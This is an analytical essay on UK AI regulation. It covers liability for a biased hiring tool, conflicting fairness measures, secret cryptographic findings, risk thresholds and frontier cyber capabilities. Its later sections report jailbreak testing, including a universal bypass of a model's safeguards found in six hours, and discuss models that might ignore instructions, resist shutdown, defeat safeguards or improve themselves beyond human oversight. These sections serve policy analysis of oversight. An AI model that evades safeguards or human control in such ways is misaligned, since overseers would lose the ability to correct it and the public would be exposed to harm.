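Discrimination is also hard to prove. Once a claimant has established facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer has to show that it did not discriminate. This rule helps, but a single rejection letter is very little evidence of how a tool treats women in general. The useful evidence is in the results for hundreds of other applicants, which the firms hold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also noted that AI systems are opaque, so even somebody with access to the results may be unable to explain them. A joint claim by many applicants could make better use of the statistics, though claims on behalf of large groups have their own problems.

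Cost can also keep people from going to court. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the committee about an Uber Eats delivery driver who could not log on to work because the facial recognition software did not recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. He struggled to find any way to resolve the problem other than going to court, which Stephenson said he could not have afforded without the commission's support because such cases are expensive and complicated. The case ended in a financial settlement in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on the software. The driver at least knew which technology was at fault, which a job applicant seldom does.

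Some automated mistakes are easier to prove. Stephenson also mentioned HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, which had tried to identify people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases, the person had not permanently left. Some might have flown out and returned over the land border from the Republic of Ireland, and others might never have taken their flight. A parent in this position can produce a payslip or a letter from a school, but Ms Smith has no document that shows how the tool would have treated her form if she had been a man.

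### Why liability usually stops at the deployer

If Ms Smith wins, Count Your Pennies pays her compensation and perhaps stops using the tool. But Quantum can keep selling the tool, the foundation model still has the same bias, and other employers may be using either one.

The Equality Act mainly binds employers and service providers. It applies to Count Your Pennies, the accountancy firm, because Ms Smith applied to it for a job. Quantum only sold the firm software, and the model developer may never have heard of the firm or Ms Smith. The UK government accepted that it can be difficult to allocate liability under equality law to anyone other than the final deployer. It said Quantum might be liable if it had acted as the firm's agent, which roughly means on its behalf and with its authority, or if it had promised by contract to comply with equality law. But such a promise would usually let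 Count Your Pennies sue Quantum, and would not help Ms Smith directly.

Ms Smith could also try a negligence claim against companies further up the supply chain. She would have to show that Quantum or the model developer owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her foreseeable damage. English courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the salary from a job the claimant didn't get. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool would therefore have a better chance than a rejected job applicant. Some British laws do not apply to companies based abroad.

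Data protection law reaches further up the chain than equality law. Malcolm said that his office's remit covers any processing of personal data, from training a model to the finished app. The model developer might therefore have to justify using past applicants' records, if British law applied to it. That would not necessarily remove the bias, because lawfully obtained records can still come from employers who mostly hired men. The remedies are uncertain too. People can ask an organisation to delete their data, but Malcolm acknowledged that a developer cannot delete it from a trained model and so may have to rely on filters or blocks.

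Holding the deployer liable has advantages. Ms Smith can sue a firm that she knows, in her own country, without working out who built what. The employer chose the tool and could have kept reading the forms itself. Some discrimination also results from how an organisation uses a system, which the developer does not control. Stephenson gave the example of police facial recognition. A Home Office report from November 2025 found that the algorithm for searching the police national database produced false matches at rates of up to 9.9 per cent for black women, which is a fault in the technology. But London's police have used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations, which a more accurate algorithm would not change.

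The deployer's liability could lead to better models. If Count Your Pennies insisted on a guarantee from Quantum, and Quantum insisted on one from the model developer, the cost of a biased tool would eventually fall on the company able to correct the bias. But according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. It found that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. An accountancy firm with a standard software subscription probably cannot negotiate the terms or test the underlying model, so it may end up paying for a fault it could not have found or repaired.

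The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, reached a more reassuring conclusion two months before the committee reported. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its view that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, because established areas of law such as contract, negligence and product liability already apply. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that contracts will probably be the main way to allocate liability, that negligence law applies where no contract covers the point, and that foundation model developers could be among those liable. The taskforce's statement is not binding and, as Stevens & Bolton note, it leaves out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities, so it offers little to somebody whose child benefit is in dispute.

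The taskforce and the committee disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The taskforce considered whether English courts could decide who was liable, and the committee considered whether the right company was liable. If contracts take priority, a company with enough bargaining power can write its contracts so that somebody else pays. English courts might be able to resolve every dispute about Ms Smith's rejection and still leave the foreign developer with little reason to correct its training data. Another parliamentary committee's report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), lists liability and redress among ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI.

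### General-purpose models and the limits of each remit

A regulator might be able to act against a developer that Ms Smith cannot sue, but the UK government conceded in 2024 that general-purpose models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. It gave the example of a biased model used in automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. The medicines regulator could order an unsafe medical device off the market, and the equality regulator could investigate the employer. If a bank then built a lending tool on the same model, a third regulator might have to find the same flaw itself.

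UK ministers noted that competition and consumer law applies to developers as well as deployers, and that some regulators could already enforce existing laws against the developers of the most capable models. But regulators usually apply existing rules when somebody deploys a system, and the government concluded that the developers of the most capable models had "the least clear legal responsibilities", although their systems presented some of the greatest potential risks.

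The regulators' evidence two years later suggests that this was still broadly true. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, but none is dedicated to it. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that it could regulate the use of AI within its own sectors but had no powers over the development of the underlying models. Some chatbots and image generators were on the edge of its online safety remit or outside it. Malcolm said that AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task with little supervision, pose a newer difficulty, because it is often hard to establish where in the supply chain a decision was made, or even whether it was made in the UK.

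When the committee asked about AI matters that none of the three regulators covered, Breeze could not immediately think of one. Later in the hearing, Breeze said that Ofcom had no powers over legal misinformation that the law does not treat as harmful to children, and knew of no other British body that did. Parliament had deliberately left such content out of the Online Safety Act. Stephenson was more concerned about uneven protection. She thought that healthcare was well regulated, so her commission could work with the health regulators on equality, but that social security was less well regulated.

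Ministers said that if they legislated on general-purpose models, new duties would ensure that developers of the most capable systems followed the principles already in the white paper, and they did not propose a sixth. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, for instance, or deal with unfair bias before or after training. In Ms Smith's case, the wording of the fairness principle was adequate, but the principle did not bind the model developer. If it had, the developer would have had to do something about the biased records before Quantum built a product on the model.

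Binding the developer would not settle what fairness requires of a model with thousands of uses, especially since measures of fairness can conflict. The new duties would also have applied only to the few companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose systems. They would probably not have covered Quantum, which turned the model into a recruitment tool and so was well placed to test it for that use. The government said only that it might eventually need to consider other firms in the supply chain.

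Ministers listed safety, security, transparency, fairness and accountability among the principles that developers would follow, but not contestability or redress. They may not have meant to exclude these, because the list began with "including". Elsewhere in the same document, they left open whether the duties should be linked to the principles at all. The omission would still matter to Ms Smith, because a developer could follow every listed principle without having to answer a complaint from her.

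### Powers and money

The equality regulator also has little money to enforce whatever duties exist. Stephenson told the committee that the commission had strong powers to gather evidence and could examine the data behind a system that appeared to discriminate, but that it lacked capacity. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. The budget had not changed since, although the commission had taken on extra work, such as gender pay gap reporting. Stephenson described the frozen budget as a 35 per cent cut over ten years. The commission expected a small increase for the coming year. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future AI needs with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with the commission.

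The other two regulators were under less pressure. Breeze said that Ofcom had the resources to cope, with around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, though its online safety work alone covers an estimated 150,000 services. Malcolm said that the Information Commissioner's Office could always do more with more money, but had to focus on where it could have the greatest effect. All three complained about the pace of change. Stephenson said that police first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it.

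The commission's frozen budget is a serious constraint, given how much the Uber Eats driver depended on its help. That is true even though regulators have an interest in asking for money and defending their remits, and the committee was openly considering a new AI regulator that might have taken over some of their work.

The committee put more emphasis on missing powers. It found that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk. This is compatible with what the regulators said, because they were mostly discussing their ability to act after something has gone wrong. More money would help people like Ms Smith, since the commission could support more claims and examine more recruitment tools. But it would not entitle anyone to test the foundation model before Quantum built on it. The committee therefore wants an AI Bill with duties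 for every firm in the supply chain (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

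## When principles conflict or set no limit

If Parliament gave every firm in the supply chain a legal duty of fairness, Quantum Talent Technologies, the company behind the tool that rejected Ms Smith, would have to decide what a fair tool does. Researchers have proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness are usually incompatible. Firms and regulators face a similar choice when two principles conflict, or when everyone accepts that a risk exists but nobody has decided how much of it to allow.

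### Incompatible kinds of fairness

A hypothetical recruitment tool screens two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first group and 20 in the second. The tool works equally well on both groups, in the sense that it passes 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and wrongly passes 20 per cent of the others.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
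| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 | 16 |
| Everyone who passes | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The applicants have good reason to call this fair. A qualified applicant has the same chance of passing in either group, and an unqualified applicant's chance is also the same in both. But the employer sees only the people who passed. Of those, four in five are qualified in the first group and one in two in the second, so an employer who notices this has an incentive to give less weight to a pass from the second group.

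The overall pass rates also differ, at 50 and 32 per cent. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains. The second group's rate is 64 per cent of the first group's, so the tool would fail this test.

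Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the arithmetic behind such conflicts in one formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the proportion of a group who are qualified. FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of unqualified people who pass, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of qualified people who fail. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of those passing who are qualified. The formula comes from two ways of counting the unqualified people who pass, as a share of all unqualified people and as a share of everyone who passes. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs almost always have to differ too.

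Suppose Quantum adjusts the tool so that 80 per cent of those who pass in the second group are qualified, as in the first, and it still passes 80 per cent of the qualified people. For the second group p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so the false positive rate has to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The tool can then wrongly pass only 4 of the 80 unqualified people, instead of 16. An unqualified applicant from the first group is now four times as likely to pass as one from the second, and the overall pass rates have moved further apart, to 50 and 20 per cent. Quantum could instead make the pass rates equal by passing 50 people from each group. But only 20 people in the second group are qualified, so at least 30 of that group's 50 passes would be mistakes.

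Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, but the two sides disagreed about which statistic mattered. In data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With reoffending rates that far apart, a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

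*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a pass or fail. It considers three conditions. The first is that a score means the same thing in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people who score 30 per cent are qualified. The second is that the average score of qualified people is the same in each group, and the third is that the average score of unqualified people is the same in each group. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly. For a simple pass or fail, Chouldechova's formula allows another exception, a tool that never passes an unqualified person. None of these is common in recruitment, and a perfect tool would still pass 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. The theorem applies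 to any method of scoring people, so it would still apply if Count Your Pennies went back to a human recruiter.

In practice the conflict is often smaller than the theorems suggest. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups and found many models that were roughly fair on several measures at once. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that the room for compromise tends to grow as a model's predictions improve. This is consistent with a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which allows approximate fairness on all three conditions when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. A regulator should therefore measure the conflict before concluding that it can't be resolved. But someone still has to decide how large a difference to accept, which the fairness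 principle doesn't specify. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the difference will not be small on every measure.

The worked example also assumes we know who is qualified. Quantum would know only whom past employers hired and perhaps how managers rated them. If those managers underrated women, the records would show too few qualified women, and a tool that reproduced the error would look accurate. Altering the data can hide the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

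The UK government's guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), acknowledges that there is "not one description of fairness". Leaving the choice to each regulator has some merit. A false positive from COMPAS could deprive a defendant of his freedom, whereas a false negative in recruitment deprives a qualified applicant of a job, so regulators in the two fields might sensibly give priority to different errors. The law on indirect discrimination also helps, but a tribunal applies it only after the tool has been used. While Quantum is designing the tool, two engineers can choose opposite measures and both say they are following the fairness principle.

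### Secrecy about weaknesses in cryptography

The UK government also accepted in the 2023 white paper that two principles could conflict. It gave the example of a regulator that cannot easily assess whether an algorithm is fair without access to sensitive personal data. Regulators were to judge which principle should take priority. In December 2026, two AI companies had to make a harder choice of this kind, between transparency and security.

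On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which helps keep online data private. The companies supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They said the findings did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. But they did not disclose the vulnerable algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government about the findings and consulted it about "what to disclose and when".

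The case for secrecy is that nobody can withdraw a mathematical method once it is public, and a criminal or a hostile state could use it before the owners of vulnerable systems had replaced them. Replacement is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace their own systems, and even their accelerated plan runs into the first half of 2027.

The case for disclosure is that people need information to protect themselves. A bank with hundreds of systems, for example, would like to know which to replace first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had made clear whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them. Without that information, rumours spread, including one that large parts of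 the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies fell sharply while investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. On 2 December the National Security Agency had both called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades and joined other US agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

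Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the companies say. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two other attacks, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code for a few hours and see whether it recovered the keys. Subtler results, like the one on AES, need more work from experts. When Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards on 30 November, independent cryptographers could say that it was not practical, but they cannot offer the same reassurance about the weaknesses that the companies have kept secret.

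Anthropic and OpenAI compromised by disclosing that the weaknesses exist and what to do about them, but not how to exploit them. This seems reasonable, since a bank can move to the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. It is harder to judge how long the secrecy will be useful. The companies warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so somebody else may find the same weaknesses before the old standards are fully replaced.

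The word "appropriate" in the British transparency principle settles part of this, because it means the principle does not require full disclosure. The UK government wrote that transparency should be proportionate to the risk and that information should go to "relevant people", so a company could tell a government and keep the details from the public. The 2024 guidance adds that some kinds of transparency could increase security risks.

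But "appropriate" does not specify how much to disclose, to whom or when. Proportionality is little help, because a more serious weakness gives people a stronger reason to want the details and also makes the details more dangerous. The guidance leaves regulators to consider what level is appropriate. In December the companies decided this themselves, in consultation with the US government. People could appeal to the same five principles to argue that the companies should have named the algorithms or that they should have said nothing.

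Arguably, the principles didn't conflict, because neither applied. The transparency principle covers information about AI systems, but the companies were keeping a mathematical fact secret. The weaknesses were in other people's systems, while the security principle covers the security of AI systems. On this narrow reading, the principles are consistent only because they don't cover a danger that an AI system had uncovered and that the National Security Agency took seriously enough to call for immediate action.

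### Numerical limits and capability thresholds

Even when principles do not conflict, they can leave open how much risk is acceptable. The safety principle calls for people to identify, assess and manage risks. Two developers could do all three, yet one could release a product with a one in a million chance of killing somebody each year and the other a product with a one in a thousand chance. The principle gives no figure that a regulator could use to show that the second product is too dangerous.

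British nuclear safety does have figures for tolerable risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. According to the HSE, Layfield thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and wanted a document to which the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

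The resulting framework divides risks into three zones, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it beyond the nuclear industry in 2001. Under its guideline figures, a risk is normally intolerable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, also has numbered targets for the frequency of faults, radiation doses and risks to workers and others. It explains these targets in guidance for its inspectors.

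Decisions about safety do not rest on these numbers alone. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of a safety report for a new reactor design, compares the calculated risks with the targets but treats the comparison as only one element of the argument that the reactor is safe enough. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, complain that industry often misuses such targets. But a published limit is at least definite enough for the public to criticise 1 in 10,000 as too high, and an engineer can be asked to show that a plant meets the limit.

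AI companies have begun to set a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as give substantial help with a cyberattack, and the company commits to extra precautions if its tests show that a model can do it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first restrict its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

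The plan does not show that OpenAI ignored its threshold, because such thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards and restricting access is one. But "critical" is different from "intolerable" in the HSE's framework, where an operator whose plant poses an intolerable risk has to reduce it almost regardless of cost. OpenAI's label describes what the model can do. It does not specify how likely a serious attack would be with the safeguards in place, or how likely it would have to be before the company refused to release the model. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the programme that applied it and chose the response, whereas Layfield had wanted the public and Parliament to have a say in what was tolerable.

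The difference is reasonable because nobody can yet calculate the annual risk of death from a general-purpose model nearly as confidently as engineers can for a reactor. A number without evidence would be worse than an honest description of a capability, and a capability is also easier to test than a probability. The ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, follows similar reasoning when it allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. Capability thresholds are a sensible way to decide when to worry, but somebody still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

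### Whether "reasonably practicable" carries over to AI

Defenders of the British principles can reply that regulators have long managed without precise limits. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". That phrase is at least as vague as "appropriate", and the duty applies to every employer in Great Britain, from nuclear operators to hairdressers. The Act is generally understood to cover the risk of a crane collapsing, even though it sets no numerical limit on that risk.

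Courts and regulators have made the phrase workable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, shows how inspectors applied this to sites with dangerous chemicals. They expected the operator to ask what more it could do to reduce the risk, and then why it had not done so. If a measure looked reasonable to an engineer, the operator had to adopt it or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

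The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that operators might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit when a risk was close to intolerable. For example, a safety valve that removed a one in ten chance of a single death would be worth about £165,000, and an operator might have to install it even if it cost £1.5 million. Even the HSE, an experienced regulator, admitted that it was unclear how the multiplier should change with the risk.

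The same calculation is much less reliable for an advanced AI model. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million and would prevent an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Using the same values, preventing those deaths is worth £1.65 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the expected benefit is £16.5 million, and with a multiplier of ten the developer should be willing to spend up to £165 million, so the safeguard is required. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the limit falls to £1.65 million and the safeguard is not required. Two competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of such an attack, and there is no series of past attacks to check their estimates against.

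Having few accidents to study doesn't by itself rule out the comparison with nuclear power, since serious reactor accidents are rare too. Nuclear engineers work out how smaller faults could combine to cause a disaster, and they can estimate how often a part such as a pump fails because they have used many of them. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and the danger may depend on what a hostile person decides to do with it. Even the nuclear figures were not designed to cover security, which the ONR's safety principles leave to a separate set of principles.

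Parts of the approach do apply to AI. The HSE expected companies to follow good practice whatever their estimate of the risk, and *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the three zones as applicable whether or not anyone can quantify a risk. Even without a figure for the chance of disaster, a regulator could require AI developers to test for known dangers, protect their models from theft and explain why they had rejected a further safeguard. But good practice normally comes from long experience, and AI companies are still inventing it. If they all do too little, a developer that does the same as its competitors will appear to have done enough.

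Foreseeability may be another obstacle. The HSE does not expect companies to take account of hazards that are not "a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm". A developer could say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody foresaw a new ability, but this would be a poor excuse for a danger the company had already described in its own thresholds. For example, if OpenAI has a "critical" category for cyberattacks, it can hardly say later that an attack with its model was unforeseeable.

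The nuclear system also makes the operator responsible for dealing with uncertainty. Under the ONR's draft principles, a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe) should identify uncertainties and make cautious assumptions about them. An operator cannot run a nuclear installation without a licence, and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. A developer needed no equivalent permission to release an AI model in Britain in 2026, so it could go ahead even if the evidence about the model's risks was inconclusive.

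## Dangerous capabilities and loss of human control

If a developer doesn't need permission to release a model, it decides for itself whether the model is safe enough. This matters most for frontier models. Of the British principles, "safety, security and robustness" deals most directly with the damage such a model could do, but how much it covers depends on how broadly we read it.

On the narrow reading, a system only has to work as its makers intended and resist attack. On the broad reading, people also have to manage every serious risk it creates, even when it works perfectly. A diagnostic tool that misses tumours fails on both readings, but the choice of reading makes a large difference for a model that helps its user commit a crime.

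### A model that attacks networks for its user

Suppose a criminal pays for access to a powerful model and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The model follows its instructions skilfully, and nobody has tampered with it. On the narrow reading, the principle doesn't cover this harm because nothing has malfunctioned.

A defender of the narrow reading might reply that the developer never intended its model to attack hospitals, but this works only if the developer trained the model to refuse such requests. A criminal who gets around the refusals has then exposed a lack of robustness. If the developer never trained the model to refuse anything, there are no refusals to get around. Under the narrow reading, a company would therefore be at fault if it tried to prevent misuse and failed, but not if it never tried. The narrow reading also doesn't cover the harm if the developer built the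 model to break into networks. A developer might do this for security firms, which break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

The broad reading covers the attack on the hospital but leaves open what the developer should do about the risk. The company could manage it by not training the model, keeping it for its own staff, offering it only to vetted security firms, or selling it to everybody with safeguards. Withholding the model would also keep it from the hospital's own security team, which could use it to find weaknesses, and may gain only a little time. The American law firm Paul Weiss (2026) argued in June that Anthropic's powerful Mythos models were unlikely to remain unique, since other developers usually catch up. But even a few months could be valuable if hospitals used them to repair their systems.

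Two developers could weigh all this honestly and reach opposite decisions, and a regulator relying only on the safety principle would have no clear basis for objecting to either decision.

### How capable the models are

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests what advanced models can do, including by setting AI agents to attack simulated networks. One of these networks simulates a company and takes 32 steps to compromise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also managed 3. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference between three and six. The later version of Mythos also beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no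 earlier model had beaten it.

These results come from simulations. They are good evidence that the capability exists, but much weaker evidence of how often a criminal would succeed against a real company, which may have staff who notice an intruder.

A test on real systems suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on the test, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for Sol.

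AI's cyber capabilities are also improving faster than before. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a year, task length grows almost threefold if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. If a regulator took a year to write guidance, the models in use by the end would therefore be much more capable than the ones it was written for.

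It is harder to tell how much criminals already use these abilities. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, and some of the increase may have come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline. The Prime Minister's Office said the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, but investigators had not finished their work.

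### Testing and staged release

Developers can reasonably reply that they already apply the broad reading of the safety principle. They identify risks through testing and manage them by adding safeguards and releasing models in stages. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a growing practice of combining safeguards during training, at release and afterwards, so that less damage results if one fails.

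OpenAI, for example, took precautions with Astra without waiting to be certain whether the model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said that it could not rule this out for Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "high" threshold. The company restricted access to Astra at first and trained it to be harder to misuse. According to OpenAI, in tests that tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that it considers higher risk, the company makes the model refuse more and monitors more of the user's activity.

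The share of forbidden requests that succeeded in these tests therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is a large improvement, but refusals cannot be the only safeguard. If a user made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed more than half the time. This is a rough illustration, because real attempts are not independent and monitoring might catch the user first.

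A developer can do all this and still leave outsiders unable to check the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and external testers had confirmed the fix, but the Institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did use external testers, but the company arranged that testing and reported the outcome itself.

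Testing and staged release therefore put the safety principle into practice, and they probably reduce misuse. But they depend on a developer willing to pay for them and delay its product. The principle does not require a less careful competitor to do the same.

### When people cannot control the model

In the hospital example, the danger comes from the criminal. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, warned in a 2025 letter to Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves". The most serious risk of this kind is loss of control.

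Both the narrow and the broad reading of the safety principle cover loss of control, although the narrow reading does not cover the attack on the hospital. Loss of control falls under the narrow reading because a model that ignores its instructions or resists being switched off is not working as its makers intended. The principle's wording is therefore adequate for this risk, but developers do not know how to comply with it reliably.

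The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). In another passage, which Burnham read to MPs the next day, they said they believe that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although they "remain highly uncertain" about this (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

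In describing its research, the AI Security Institute says it "cannot currently guarantee" that highly capable systems will act in line with human intentions. It adds that developers do not design misuse safeguards to withstand a model that deliberately tries to defeat them. Researchers are working on measures that would, but they have to test them on stand-in models in simulated settings. Measures that work in these tests may not contain more capable models later.

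This is a new difficulty for the claim that the principles cover the risks "when implemented effectively". In the case of Ms Smith, the job applicant whom a biased tool rejected, people knew roughly what effective implementation would involve: testing the tool on men and women, correcting it and answering her complaint. The obstacles were law, money and access to evidence. With loss of control, the technical knowledge is missing as well. A developer could hire excellent engineers and cooperate with every regulator, and still be unable to show that its next model would follow instructions.

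If effective implementation means that the model reliably stays under control, it may not yet be technically possible for highly capable models. The claim would then depend on methods that may not exist yet. If it means only doing the best that current methods allow, a developer could implement the principle fully and still lose control of the model. In the worst case, nobody could remedy the breach, because people would have lost the ability to correct the system.

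A developer could still comply without any new technique by not building a model until it can show that people will be able to control the model. Aviation regulators treat aircraft in roughly this way. The broad reading permits developers to wait, since not building a model is one way to manage its risks, but does not require them to. No British regulator could require it in 2026 either.

### How speculative the danger is

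Much of the concern in the letter is about companies using AI to build better AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains how this could weaken human control. AI agents already write and run code and carry out experiments for their developers, although people still set research priorities and judge the results. As models improve, they can do more of this research, which could produce better models sooner. Capabilities might then advance faster than people can measure them or test safeguards. Each model would also have more influence over the next one. If AI did this research without human intervention, the process would be recursive self-improvement.

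The companies are partway to building AI that improves itself. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable, but warns that it might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

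Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls recursive self-improvement speculative and questions the evidence for it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would previously have done in two. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". On these figures, AI assistance added a little under ten months of progress. But Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, because it might help competitors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister who wants an international treaty on the technology, acknowledged that some people dismiss the warnings as "marketing hype", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges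 AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

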